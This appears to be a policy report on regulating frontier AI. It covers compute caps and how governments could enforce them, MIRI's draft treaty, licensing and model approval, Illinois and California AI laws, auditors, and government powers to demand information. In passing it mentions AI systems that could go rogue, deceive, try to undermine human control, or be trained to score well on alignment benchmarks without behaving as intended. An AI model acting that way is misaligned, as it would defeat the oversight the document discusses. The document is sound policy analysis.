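A developer may restart training after a fault, or train several versions and keep the best. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* argues that leaving out discarded work lets developers hide a substantial part of a project. This matters most for thresholds that measure a project's total effort. A cap can instead apply to each run separately, making an oversized run illegal even if the developer discards the result.

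In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to favour what worked. Suppose the model generates ten attempts for each one it learns from. Generating them takes 20 operations per parameter for every 6 used in learning, so a rule that counted only the learning would miss more than three quarters of the total. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes the Commission's test as covering computation that directly contributes to updating parameters. Generating attempts fits that description, since the model can't learn without them, but a company could argue that the attempts it discards shouldn't count.

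Continual learning is even harder to cap, because a model that keeps learning from its users has no final run to measure. Under existing EU guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If officials applied a similar test to each update separately, a developer could add 30 per cent ten times and reach four times the original compute. A running total for each model and its descendants would prevent this, but a popular model would eventually reach the cap and have to stop learning. A yearly allowance would let it keep learning, but its total compute would then grow without limit.

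A legislature can settle all of these questions by choosing a definition, much as it defines taxable income, without a science of AI risk. But careless drafting does more damage in a cap than in a reporting threshold. A developer that crosses a threshold only has to file paperwork, while exceeding a cap may be a crime, and courts tend to read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Requiring developers to report at, say, half the cap would bring disputes to officials' attention before the developer had broken the law.

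### Enforcing a cap on domestic companies

Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. But a government can use ordinary legal powers to check a company's figures.

Enforcement of a compute cap can begin with sworn records. A law could make developers declare each large run in advance, keep the logs, and have a senior executive sign the totals under penalty of perjury. Most of these logs already exist, because AI companies record experiments and jobs to keep track of their chips, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) points out. A false declaration would have to match the logs, and any engineer who worked on the run could expose it.

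Cloud providers, which rent computing power to other companies, can supply a second set of figures. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains that a provider can estimate how much computation a customer has used from the number of chips, their top speed, and how long and how intensively the customer used them, mostly with data it already collects for billing. These figures don't show what the chips were doing. Software can often identify the type of work, and Ansari cites a test in which it identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A customer can also divide its work among providers so that none sees the total, so officials would have to combine the providers' reports. A company that owns its data centres has no outside provider to report on it.

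Records of chip purchases are useful mainly for identifying companies that have too few chips to exceed the cap. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would have cost more than $300 million, a sale that few sellers could handle and any seller would remember. A company with 500 H100s can't reach 10^25 FLOP within a year even if it uses them for nothing else, while one with 10,000 could do so about twelve times. The largest developers own far more than that and use many of their chips to serve customers, so an inventory can't show that they stayed under the cap.

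Monitoring electricity use has the same limitation. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, enough for a utility to notice, but Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. Power monitoring is therefore a good way to find an undeclared data centre, but it can't reliably prove a violation.

Inspectors can then visit the site, compare the chips with the inventory, read the logs and question the staff. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and that meat producers can't slaughter animals without a government inspector present. Meat inspectors struggled to judge whether a company's safety plan was adequate, but checking whether an operation count exceeds a fixed cap is simpler.

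Penalties have to be large enough to outweigh the gain. The AI Act's fines for developers of general-purpose models go up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Suppose a company expects an illegal run to bring in an extra $5 billion and sees a 50 per cent chance of getting caught. A fine would have to exceed $10 billion to deter it, and the 3 per cent limit allows that only for a company with sales of more than $330 billion a year. Prison sentences for the executives who approve an illegal run would be harder to treat as a business expense, and a court order to delete the model would remove the gain.

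Together these methods could probably enforce a cap against frontier developers without special hardware. Belfield expected that regulators would need to watch only 5 to 10 companies, and suggested that governments could let companies accumulate advanced chips only if they complied. To hide a large run, the developer and its staff would have to lie consistently, and often a cloud provider or chip seller would too. Enforcement would be weaker against a company that trained abroad, or if the cap were so low that many small companies could break it.

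### Enforcing a cap between rival states

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A cap that both countries accept would last longer, but each would suspect the other of cheating.

Sworn records lose most of their value in this setting, because no foreign court can punish a company that lies on its own government's orders. Reports from cloud providers have the same weakness. Chip sales are somewhat better evidence, because a few companies dominate production. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them. But China has a growing supply chain of its own that foreigners can't readily audit.

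Satellites and other intelligence methods don't require the other side's consent. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate how small a cluster of chips such methods could find. The table shows these estimates alongside the time a cluster of each size would need to reach three possible caps, assuming each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

| H100s in the cluster | Could outsiders find it? | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
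|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, hard to hide | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Probably | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100 | Difficult | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |

A high cap is much easier to verify than a low one. To break a cap of 10^26 FLOP within a year, a government would need about 8,000 H100s, which other countries could perhaps find. It would need only about 80 to break a cap of 10^24 FLOP in the same time.

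On-site inspection could narrow the gap. AI Frontiers' commentary proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and computing logs, and physical access to the data centres. Sceptics object that no government would expose its companies' secrets, and that tools for checking a computation without revealing it are not yet secure against a state. The commentary replies that spies can already steal most of those secrets, so inspection would reveal little more. It adds that American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads by hand for more than two decades.

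The disagreement is mainly about how much access governments would tolerate. Inspectors who were let in could do much of what a domestic regulator does, but governments that refused them would need technology that could reassure the other side without that access. The reply about spies is also not fully convincing, because a government that believes its secrets are leaking may prefer improving its security to admitting inspectors. Inspectors in known companies can't see a secret project elsewhere. To find one, the commentary relies on comparing chip production with declared chips, backed by satellite images and electricity data, and the comparison is only as reliable as the production records.

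### What hardware could add

Ansari sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into four levels of readiness. The ratings are his own reading of the published literature, and classified work may be further ahead.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records; detection of AI training where customers cooperate; rough power monitoring; site inspection; export controls |
| Near term | Identity checks on cloud customers; a registry of chips; software that estimates a chip's location |
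| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant operation counters on chips; cryptographic proof of how a model was trained; built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only when several governments approve it |

Some of the missing devices resemble existing ones. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's internal software can access them. The H100 can also run a computation in a protected area and certify what software ran there. But the designs Ansari reviewed did not extend this protection to a job running across many chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

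Estimating a chip's location is closer to being usable. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic question and times the answer. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is close by. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Belfield describes a similar way to detect undeclared runs. Auditors would send questions to randomly chosen chips and treat a late answer as a sign that the chip may be busy with something else.

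Hardware can be useful even if some chips can be tampered with. A state with a good laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but Ansari thinks it could not plausibly do this to thousands of chips. He would accept chips that show when they have been tampered with, since nuclear inspectors rely on seals in much the same way. A back door added at the factory would be a bigger threat, because it could affect a whole production run.

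His main conclusion is that existing methods are good enough for domestic rules, but the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least developed. On-chip counters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and about 4 more years to spread. Governments have the leverage to require such devices because chip manufacturing is concentrated, but that concentration might erode by 2032 on his pessimistic estimate or 2036 on his optimistic one. Site inspection is a major exception, because he lists it among both the methods usable now and the core tools of a treaty. His taxonomy is therefore compatible with AI Frontiers' view that two determined governments could begin without new technology, although inspections take a lot of labour and can't easily be continuous.

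### MIRI's proposed treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would rely on inspectors for verification at first and add hardware-based methods later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the race to superintelligence as a coordination problem in which nobody wants machines that go rogue, but more capable AI brings benefits. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and either could veto a decision of its technical body. Other countries would join in return for access to chips, or face sanctions and export limits.

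The treaty divides training runs by size:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal unless the technical body grants an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

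People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, but could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further.

Chip registration makes these limits enforceable. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would submit a register of the chips in these clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories so that new chips went straight into the register.

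At the facilities, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gave the same result. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If they still couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. This rule matters for the dependence claim because the owner of the chips would lose the use of them if verification tools were too immature.

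The limit of 16 H100s is the weakest part of the scheme. Scher and colleagues chose it because a cluster of that size would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent efficiency. But MIRI concedes that clusters that small probably can't be monitored reliably. A government could hide 100 H100s much more easily than 10,000, and 100 would reach the cap in less than four months on the same assumptions.

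The treaty also depends on a judgement that existing models are safe to keep running. Scher and colleagues thought that, as of August 2025, those models were not obviously capable of doing much research that would advance superintelligence. They warn that monitoring would become more difficult, and perhaps impossible, if models gained that ability before the treaty took effect. Inspectors would then have to check what models were working on, which is harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

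MIRI set its cap at 10^24 operations out of caution. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how many operations it would take to create superintelligence, so they chose a number below what frontier models use. It is a third of the 3 × 10^24 that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. The proposal shows that governments can set a severe limit without evaluations, but the losses could be large. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose useful AI and that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

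### Keeping a cap well aimed

Even a perfectly enforced cap limits only one source of a model's ability. Developers can also improve a finished model through further training, or let it use more computation on each answer. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, although reinforcement learning on some recent models has taken much more. MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 for existing models would restrict further training, but a model that took 10^25 to train could still receive another 1 per cent of its original compute.

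A cap closes one loophole in thresholds that apply only to models on the market. Under such a threshold, a developer can train a very large model, keep it private, and sell a small one trained on its outputs. A cap makes training the large model illegal, but developers can still train small models on the outputs of a large one that predates the cap or comes from a country outside it.

Computation at the time of use is harder to limit. *Keep the Future Human* suggests measuring it as the rate of computation that goes into a model's outputs. A limit on that rate might slow an AI system doing research by itself. But the same chips serve millions of ordinary users, so officials would have to distinguish one large task from many small ones.

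Improving algorithmic efficiency is the biggest problem for a fixed compute cap. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and others that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, and MIRI says more recent data suggest a much faster trend. If efficiency improves by a factor of 3 every year, after three years a fixed cap permits 27 times as much effective compute, which is the number of operations today's methods would need for the same result. If it improves by a factor of 6 every year, the cap permits 216 times as much.

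| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Effective compute under a fixed cap of 10^25, after three years | Cap needed to hold effective compute at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

A legislature could write a schedule into the law, such as dividing the cap by 3 every year, instead of measuring how fast training efficiency improves. If efficiency actually improved by a factor of 6 each year, the cap would be 8 times too high after three years, and if efficiency had stopped improving, the cap would be 27 times too low. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and others estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about 7 by itself.

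To decide how far to lower the cap, officials would therefore need to evaluate whether this year's small models can do what larger ones did a few years ago. This is easier than determining whether a model is safe, because it only requires comparing two models on the same tasks. But the tasks would have to reflect dangerous abilities, since a developer might make models more efficient at mathematics without making them better at biology. Under MIRI's treaty, models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be evaluated partly for this purpose.

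Lowering the cap also makes it harder to enforce, since smaller runs need fewer chips. If efficiency tripled each year, MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to less than one after three years to give the same protection. Regulators would have to monitor individual computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Training spread across many sites would make enforcement harder still. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters in this way, although nobody knows whether the method can keep up with the frontier. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is far below 10^25 but above MIRI's threshold for monitoring.

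Scher and colleagues conclude that a cap can't last unless governments also restrict research into more efficient training. Their treaty would ban or monitor work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, while allowing research on particular applications. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could interview many of them. But officials couldn't detect a new idea from electricity bills, and they would have to judge which papers and experiments bring superintelligence closer. Such a broad standard would be harder to define and enforce than the cap itself, which is a bright-line rule.

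## Licensing and rules that attach to the developer

A compute cap goes out of date whenever someone finds a way to do more with fewer operations. Lawmakers can avoid that problem by applying the law to the company instead of its models. People often confuse the different ways to do this.

Under a company-based trigger, a law covers a developer because of a fact about the company, such as its yearly spending. Many American employment laws, for example, cover only employers above a certain size. The resulting duties can be as light as filing a form. Under a company licence, the developer needs permission to operate, which officials can refuse or take away, just as a bank needs a charter before it takes deposits. Under model approval, the developer needs permission for each model, just as a drug company needs the FDA's approval for every new drug.

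Lawmakers can adopt a trigger without requiring a licence, or license companies without reviewing their models. The usual objection to licensing is that nobody can set a pass mark for a general-purpose model. This applies to model approval, but often not to triggers or company licences.

### The case for a company-based trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Ball is a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan is one of the tort law writers Weil was answering.

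Ball and Ramakrishnan begin with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. That same month, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A Microsoft paper estimated that it had about 100 billion parameters, although Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that the figure may be wrong. A model of that size would reach 10^26 operations only after training on about 170 trillion tokens, roughly ten times what Meta reported using for its Llama 3 models. Much of o1-mini's ability came from reinforcement learning, which then took relatively few operations, and from computation during use, which a training threshold doesn't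 count.

Lawmakers could instead base the trigger on dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts dispute which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Such properties would also probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. And a developer could stay outside the law by not looking for them, much as companies in Coglianese and Lazer's model avoid planning. Losing that information would be serious because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these models.

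Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect this trigger to need less updating than a compute threshold, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the models do. They estimate that the United States has five to ten such companies.

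Spending is easy to observe, though not as easy as speed. A large technology company's published accounts give its total research budget but not the share that goes to general-purpose AI, so the law would have to require separate figures. The sample definition also depends on a project's "express or foreseeable aim", which could lead to disputes about borderline projects. But accountants and courts settle similar disputes about research tax credits, and a company that spends $10 billion a year on training large models would exceed the threshold however the definition was read.

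Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. The safety of a deployed AI system similarly depends on how the developer monitors it, updates it and responds to new attacks. For drugs, it makes sense to regulate the product, because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does later.

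Some risks don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A developer might also own one model that is a skilled autonomous agent and a weaker one that has learned unpublished data about biological weapons. Together they could be dangerous even if neither was on its own.

The comparison with banks also shows that supervision can require many staff and a lot of data. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) reports that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators see hundreds or thousands of figures on each bank every quarter. No agency has comparable staff or data for AI. Supervising ten companies would take far fewer examiners, but those examiners would need skills for which the same companies pay very high salaries.

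### Developers near and below the trigger

A developer might try to escape a spending trigger by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law. An attempt would also be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

If licensing applies only above a high spending threshold, the largest companies bear the cost at first and start-ups are exempt. This counters the common criticism that licensing protects incumbents, but less well for a demanding licence than for light duties. A company whose spending was approaching $1 billion would have to obtain a licence just as it began to compete with companies that already had one. Officials might also come to prefer a concentrated industry. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that drug approval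 is feasible partly because fairly few companies work on any one disease.

Capable developers that spend less than the trigger are a bigger problem. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects the cost of any expensive AI capability to fall to about a tenth within roughly a year. At that rate, a capability that cost $1 billion to develop this year would cost $100 million next year and $10 million the year after. A spending trigger that covered the first developers to reach a dangerous capability would therefore miss the many that reached it two years later.

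Ball responds that regulating the frontier would let officials learn what a few supervised companies' models could do before many unsupervised companies had the same capabilities. That helps if governments use the time, for instance to protect water systems and hospitals from cyberattacks. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend investing heavily in such protections if dangerous capabilities spread, but admit they have no very good answer to how the law should treat developers behind the frontier. Strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt such limits would work without close international coordination.

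A company above the trigger raises a related difficulty if it publishes its weights, because other people can then remove the safeguards and the developer usually can't monitor what they do. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change. A licence could forbid companies to publish dangerous models, but identifying those models would require evaluations. Forbidding covered companies to publish any weights would need no evaluations, but it would deprive researchers and small businesses of many harmless models.

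### What a licence could require

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of duties, from simple disclosure to the regime for nuclear power, in which plants need operating licences, staff need security clearances and operators must complete formal training. They don't endorse a licence or any other particular set of duties. Some conditions that lawmakers might put in an AI licence require more knowledge of the model than others.

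| Condition | What an official would check | What would remain a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Whether hired attackers can reach the weights | How much protection is enough |
| Named responsible officer | Whether she reports to the board and can stop a release | Whether she would use that power |
| Financial resources | Accounts and insurance policies | How large a loss to plan for |
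| Record-keeping | Whether training and testing logs are complete | Which records will matter later |
| Staff vetting | Whether the company screened everyone with access | How strict the screening should be |
| Testing before release | Whether the company ran the listed tests and kept the results | Whether the tests would reveal a danger |
| Proof of safety | Whether the model is safe | Nearly everything, until better evaluations exist |

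An official can check the first five conditions without evaluating a model. Lawmakers still have to decide how much security or money to require. Knowing what a thief could do with the model would help, but they can set a level without knowing that. They could, for example, require every covered company to withstand attacks by professional criminals, and hire people to test its defenses by attempting such attacks.

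These conditions would change how companies behave, but security requirements probably do the most to prevent a catastrophe directly. They make theft harder and can keep a model under test away from the internet. The other conditions do less, because a well-funded company with excellent records and carefully vetted staff could still train a model that it can't control.

A licence also gives officials a stronger sanction than a fine, because a developer that lost its licence would have to close. But the threat may not be believable if hospitals and government departments rely on the developer's models, since revoking the licence would hurt those users too. A licensing law would therefore need milder penalties, such as barring new training runs while existing services continued.

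### Approving each model

Requiring a company to prove safety before it gets a licence makes licensing something like drug approval. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto. The company must run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may go on to the next stage.

The combination gives companies a reason to test. Regulators usually want more evidence than a company would want for itself, and a company that hopes to sell new drugs for decades has to avoid a reputation for hiding bad results. The veto therefore helped produce good drug trials, which is a reason not to wait for good tests before creating a regulator.

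Approval worked for drugs under conditions that AI mostly doesn't meet. A drug regulator can identify the product because a molecule stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy. Ball notes that developers update their AI models almost weekly. Guha's group said a regulator must decide which updates need new approval, and such frequent updates make that harder.

Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Liver damage, for example, is a common side effect with established measurements, and a large enough trial shows how often it happens. Nobody has a comparable list of what a frontier model might do, let alone how likely each outcome is. Carpenter and Ezell draw a warning from finance, where officials ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis but included no scenario with a severe enough fall in house prices.

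Drug trials take place in hospitals and the regulator follows them as they happen, but AI developers test their models in private and are reluctant to share the details. Even the FDA loses influence once it has approved a drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that their makers had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies after five years.

Deciding when to require approval is harder still. A drug that fails its trials does no harm if it is never sold, but someone could steal the weights of a model that failed. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval before a large training run. Because there is no model to test at that stage, the regulator could assess only the size of the run and the developer's plans and security. Approval before training would therefore amount to a company licence with a compute limit.

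Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier models may not exist yet, although they could develop. The conditions for approving drugs in the United States developed gradually. In 1906 the government gained the power to inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but it did not review most new drugs before sale until the 1930s or require proof that they worked until 1962. Better trials, lighter regulation and several disasters came before these requirements. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this gradual approach is risky if the worst AI accidents would be hard to recover from.

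If lawmakers required approval anyway, the effect would depend on who had the burden of proof. A regulator that had to approve every model not shown to be dangerous would approve nearly all of them. A regulator that required proof of safety could approve almost none, and the law would become a moratorium until evaluations improved.

### The American laws

No American measure enacted by late 2026 creates a true licence or requires a developer to prove that a model is safe. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template that began with California's SB 53 and spread to New York, through the RAISE Act, and then to Illinois.

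| Measure | Whom it covers | What a developer needs in order to operate | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on the largest | Nothing from the state | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same companies | A filed disclosure statement | None required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same companies | A filed disclosure statement and a fee | Annual audit from 2028 |
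| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Organisations that audit or assess AI | Nothing | Available to developers that want one |
| White House Accord | The companies that signed | Nothing | An external auditor, promised but not enforceable |

The governor of Illinois signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act sets thresholds for both computation and revenue. It defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Counting affiliates makes it harder for a company to avoid these duties by splitting up.

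Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a mixed trigger could be a sensible step towards a purely company-based one. But revenue and spending triggers can give different results. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product would exceed their $1 billion spending trigger but escape the heavier duties in Illinois, which depend on revenue. Some of those duties apply only to models above 10^26 operations, so they might not cover a successor to o1-mini even though the law covered its developer.

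From January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. This is a registration scheme. The statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the Act does not let the state's emergency management agency refuse a company on safety grounds. A later legislature could turn the scheme into a licence by adding conditions to the form. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of one per cent of the smallest covered company's revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists disclosure statements among the features that Illinois shares with the earlier laws.

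An Illinois law will require each large developer in the state to publish and follow a safety framework from 2028, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act already do. All three laws also require incident reports. The Illinois framework must cover security for unreleased weights, internal governance and risks from the company's own use of its models, all of which concern the company more than any one product. It must also explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous. Because the company writes its own tests and thresholds, the state doesn't need any to enforce the framework. Penalties for breaking it can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

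The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the weakest legal force. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These resemble the licence conditions that need no evaluation, but the accord is voluntary. A company that dropped its auditor would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but not a penalty under the accord. The accord would probably not exempt a company from the Illinois audit, because a federal scheme can substitute for that audit only if it requires equivalent ones.

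### What an auditor can certify

Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from companies' own disclosures to independent verification. The auditor verifies compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, which is narrower than verifying safety.

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test each model on 200 questions about making pathogens, and to withhold any model that answers more than 60 per cent correctly. A new model scores 55 per cent and the developer releases it. An auditor can read the logs, check that staff tested the released version, and confirm that the right executive approved the decision. She can also assess whether that executive had real authority, since the Act requires a detailed assessment of internal controls. She can't certify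 that a model scoring 55 per cent can't help a terrorist, or that 60 per cent is the right limit, and the company would also have passed the audit if it had set the limit at 90 per cent.

Financial auditors work under a similar restriction. They give an opinion on whether a company's accounts follow accounting rules, not on whether the company is a good investment. But accounting has detailed rules about what counts as revenue, and companies don't write their own. The Illinois Act requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which tell an auditor how to gather evidence but not which AI tests to accept.

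Penalizing a company for breaking its own framework gives it a reason to promise less, as does the prospect of negligence suits. Publication partly offsets this. A developer must explain any material change to its framework within 30 days, and journalists and competitors can compare one company's limits with another's. The public also gets the audit report, though the company may remove trade secrets and security details.

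These audits are still worth having because they help detect and prove breaches, such as a skipped test or a misreported result, that outsiders would otherwise struggle to discover. But the company still chooses the level of safety.

### Who checks the verifiers

A developer in Illinois chooses its auditor and pays for the audit. The Act forbids either from having a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before 2008 because the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings.

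Ball's proposal relies more heavily on private bodies. The government would authorise several of them to certify developers, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball hopes the certifiers would compete to find better methods, but they might also compete to be lenient, so he includes safeguards against this. The government would then need to judge the certifiers, which amounts to licensing them.

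California has adopted a milder version of Ball's proposal. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) names Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the proposal, as the source of SB 813. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also set procedures for deciding whether to suspend or remove a verifier, taking account of incompetence and conflicts of interest. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, and they have much less reason to volunteer because the law omits Ball's protection from lawsuits and treats an audit only as relevant evidence in court.

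Under SB 813, applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency doesn't have to invent tests, but it must judge whether an applicant's tests are good enough, which takes much of the same knowledge. It must also convene standards working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers have knowledge the agency lacks, but their employers would benefit from easy standards.

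AB 1405, which the governor signed on the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The California Chamber of Commerce had called the bill premature, arguing that AI auditing had no objective standards, Citizen Portal reported. Its witness warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to inconsistent or questionable audits and create distrust. This objection, which applies the dependence claim to auditors, is a good reason not to treat registration as proof of skill. It is weaker against independence requirements, because officials can find out who owns or pays an auditor without knowing how to test a model.

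California's agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for verifiers, the same day the Illinois audit requirement begins. The first companies to hire auditors may therefore have to decide for themselves who is competent, without California's criteria.

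## Government powers to demand information

An official can demand a developer's records before anyone has settled who is competent to audit the developer. The official has to know which company to ask and what records it keeps, but doesn't have to judge whether its models are safe. The company can comply without inventing a safeguard.

This makes the lever popular even with sceptics such as Koonin. The records also provide evidence for writing later rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about verifying and auditing AI companies before the science is ready, since there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught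 the model to do well on them. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence, because nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements.

The table lists the main powers from the least to the most intrusive.

| Power | Example | What officials or evaluators get | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | New York, Illinois | Names, owners and contacts | Which models the company has |
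| Regular reports | US order of 2023; SB 53 | Training plans, test results or summaries of risk | Anything the company didn't study |
| Incident reports | SB 53, RAISE Act | An account of a serious failure | Failures nobody noticed |
| Binding requests | European Commission, FTC | Answers and documents | Questions nobody thought to ask |
| Inspection | European Commission | Access to the model itself | Problems the tests don't reveal |
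| Embedded evaluators | METR at Anthropic (voluntary) | Internal tools and conversations with staff | Whatever they lack time to read |

### Registration and regular reports

Registration gives officials a list of companies to question. New York and Illinois have adopted it for large frontier developers, but California's SB 53 has no register. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines a US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would let officials demand a model's code, training data and weights. Without a register, officials would already have to know which companies to investigate, and they would have no reason to look at one that had released nothing.

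The main American attempt to require regular reports from AI companies lasted less than 15 months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. The order required reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Until the government wrote its guidance on such tests, companies had to report the results of any they had already run on certain dangers, including biological weapons and software attacks, so officials could demand results before anyone agreed on the right tests.

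In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The scheme ended because of that revocation, not a technical problem. A president can cancel a predecessor's order in a day, so a reporting duty is more durable in a statute, which stays in force until the legislature repeals it.

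A California statute, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Kwon and Casper note that the state gets this summary without the test data behind it, and that no independent body checks it. A company can also write one document for the state and another for its own use. The blogger thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic did this when it wrote a safety framework to comply with SB 53 alongside its existing policy.

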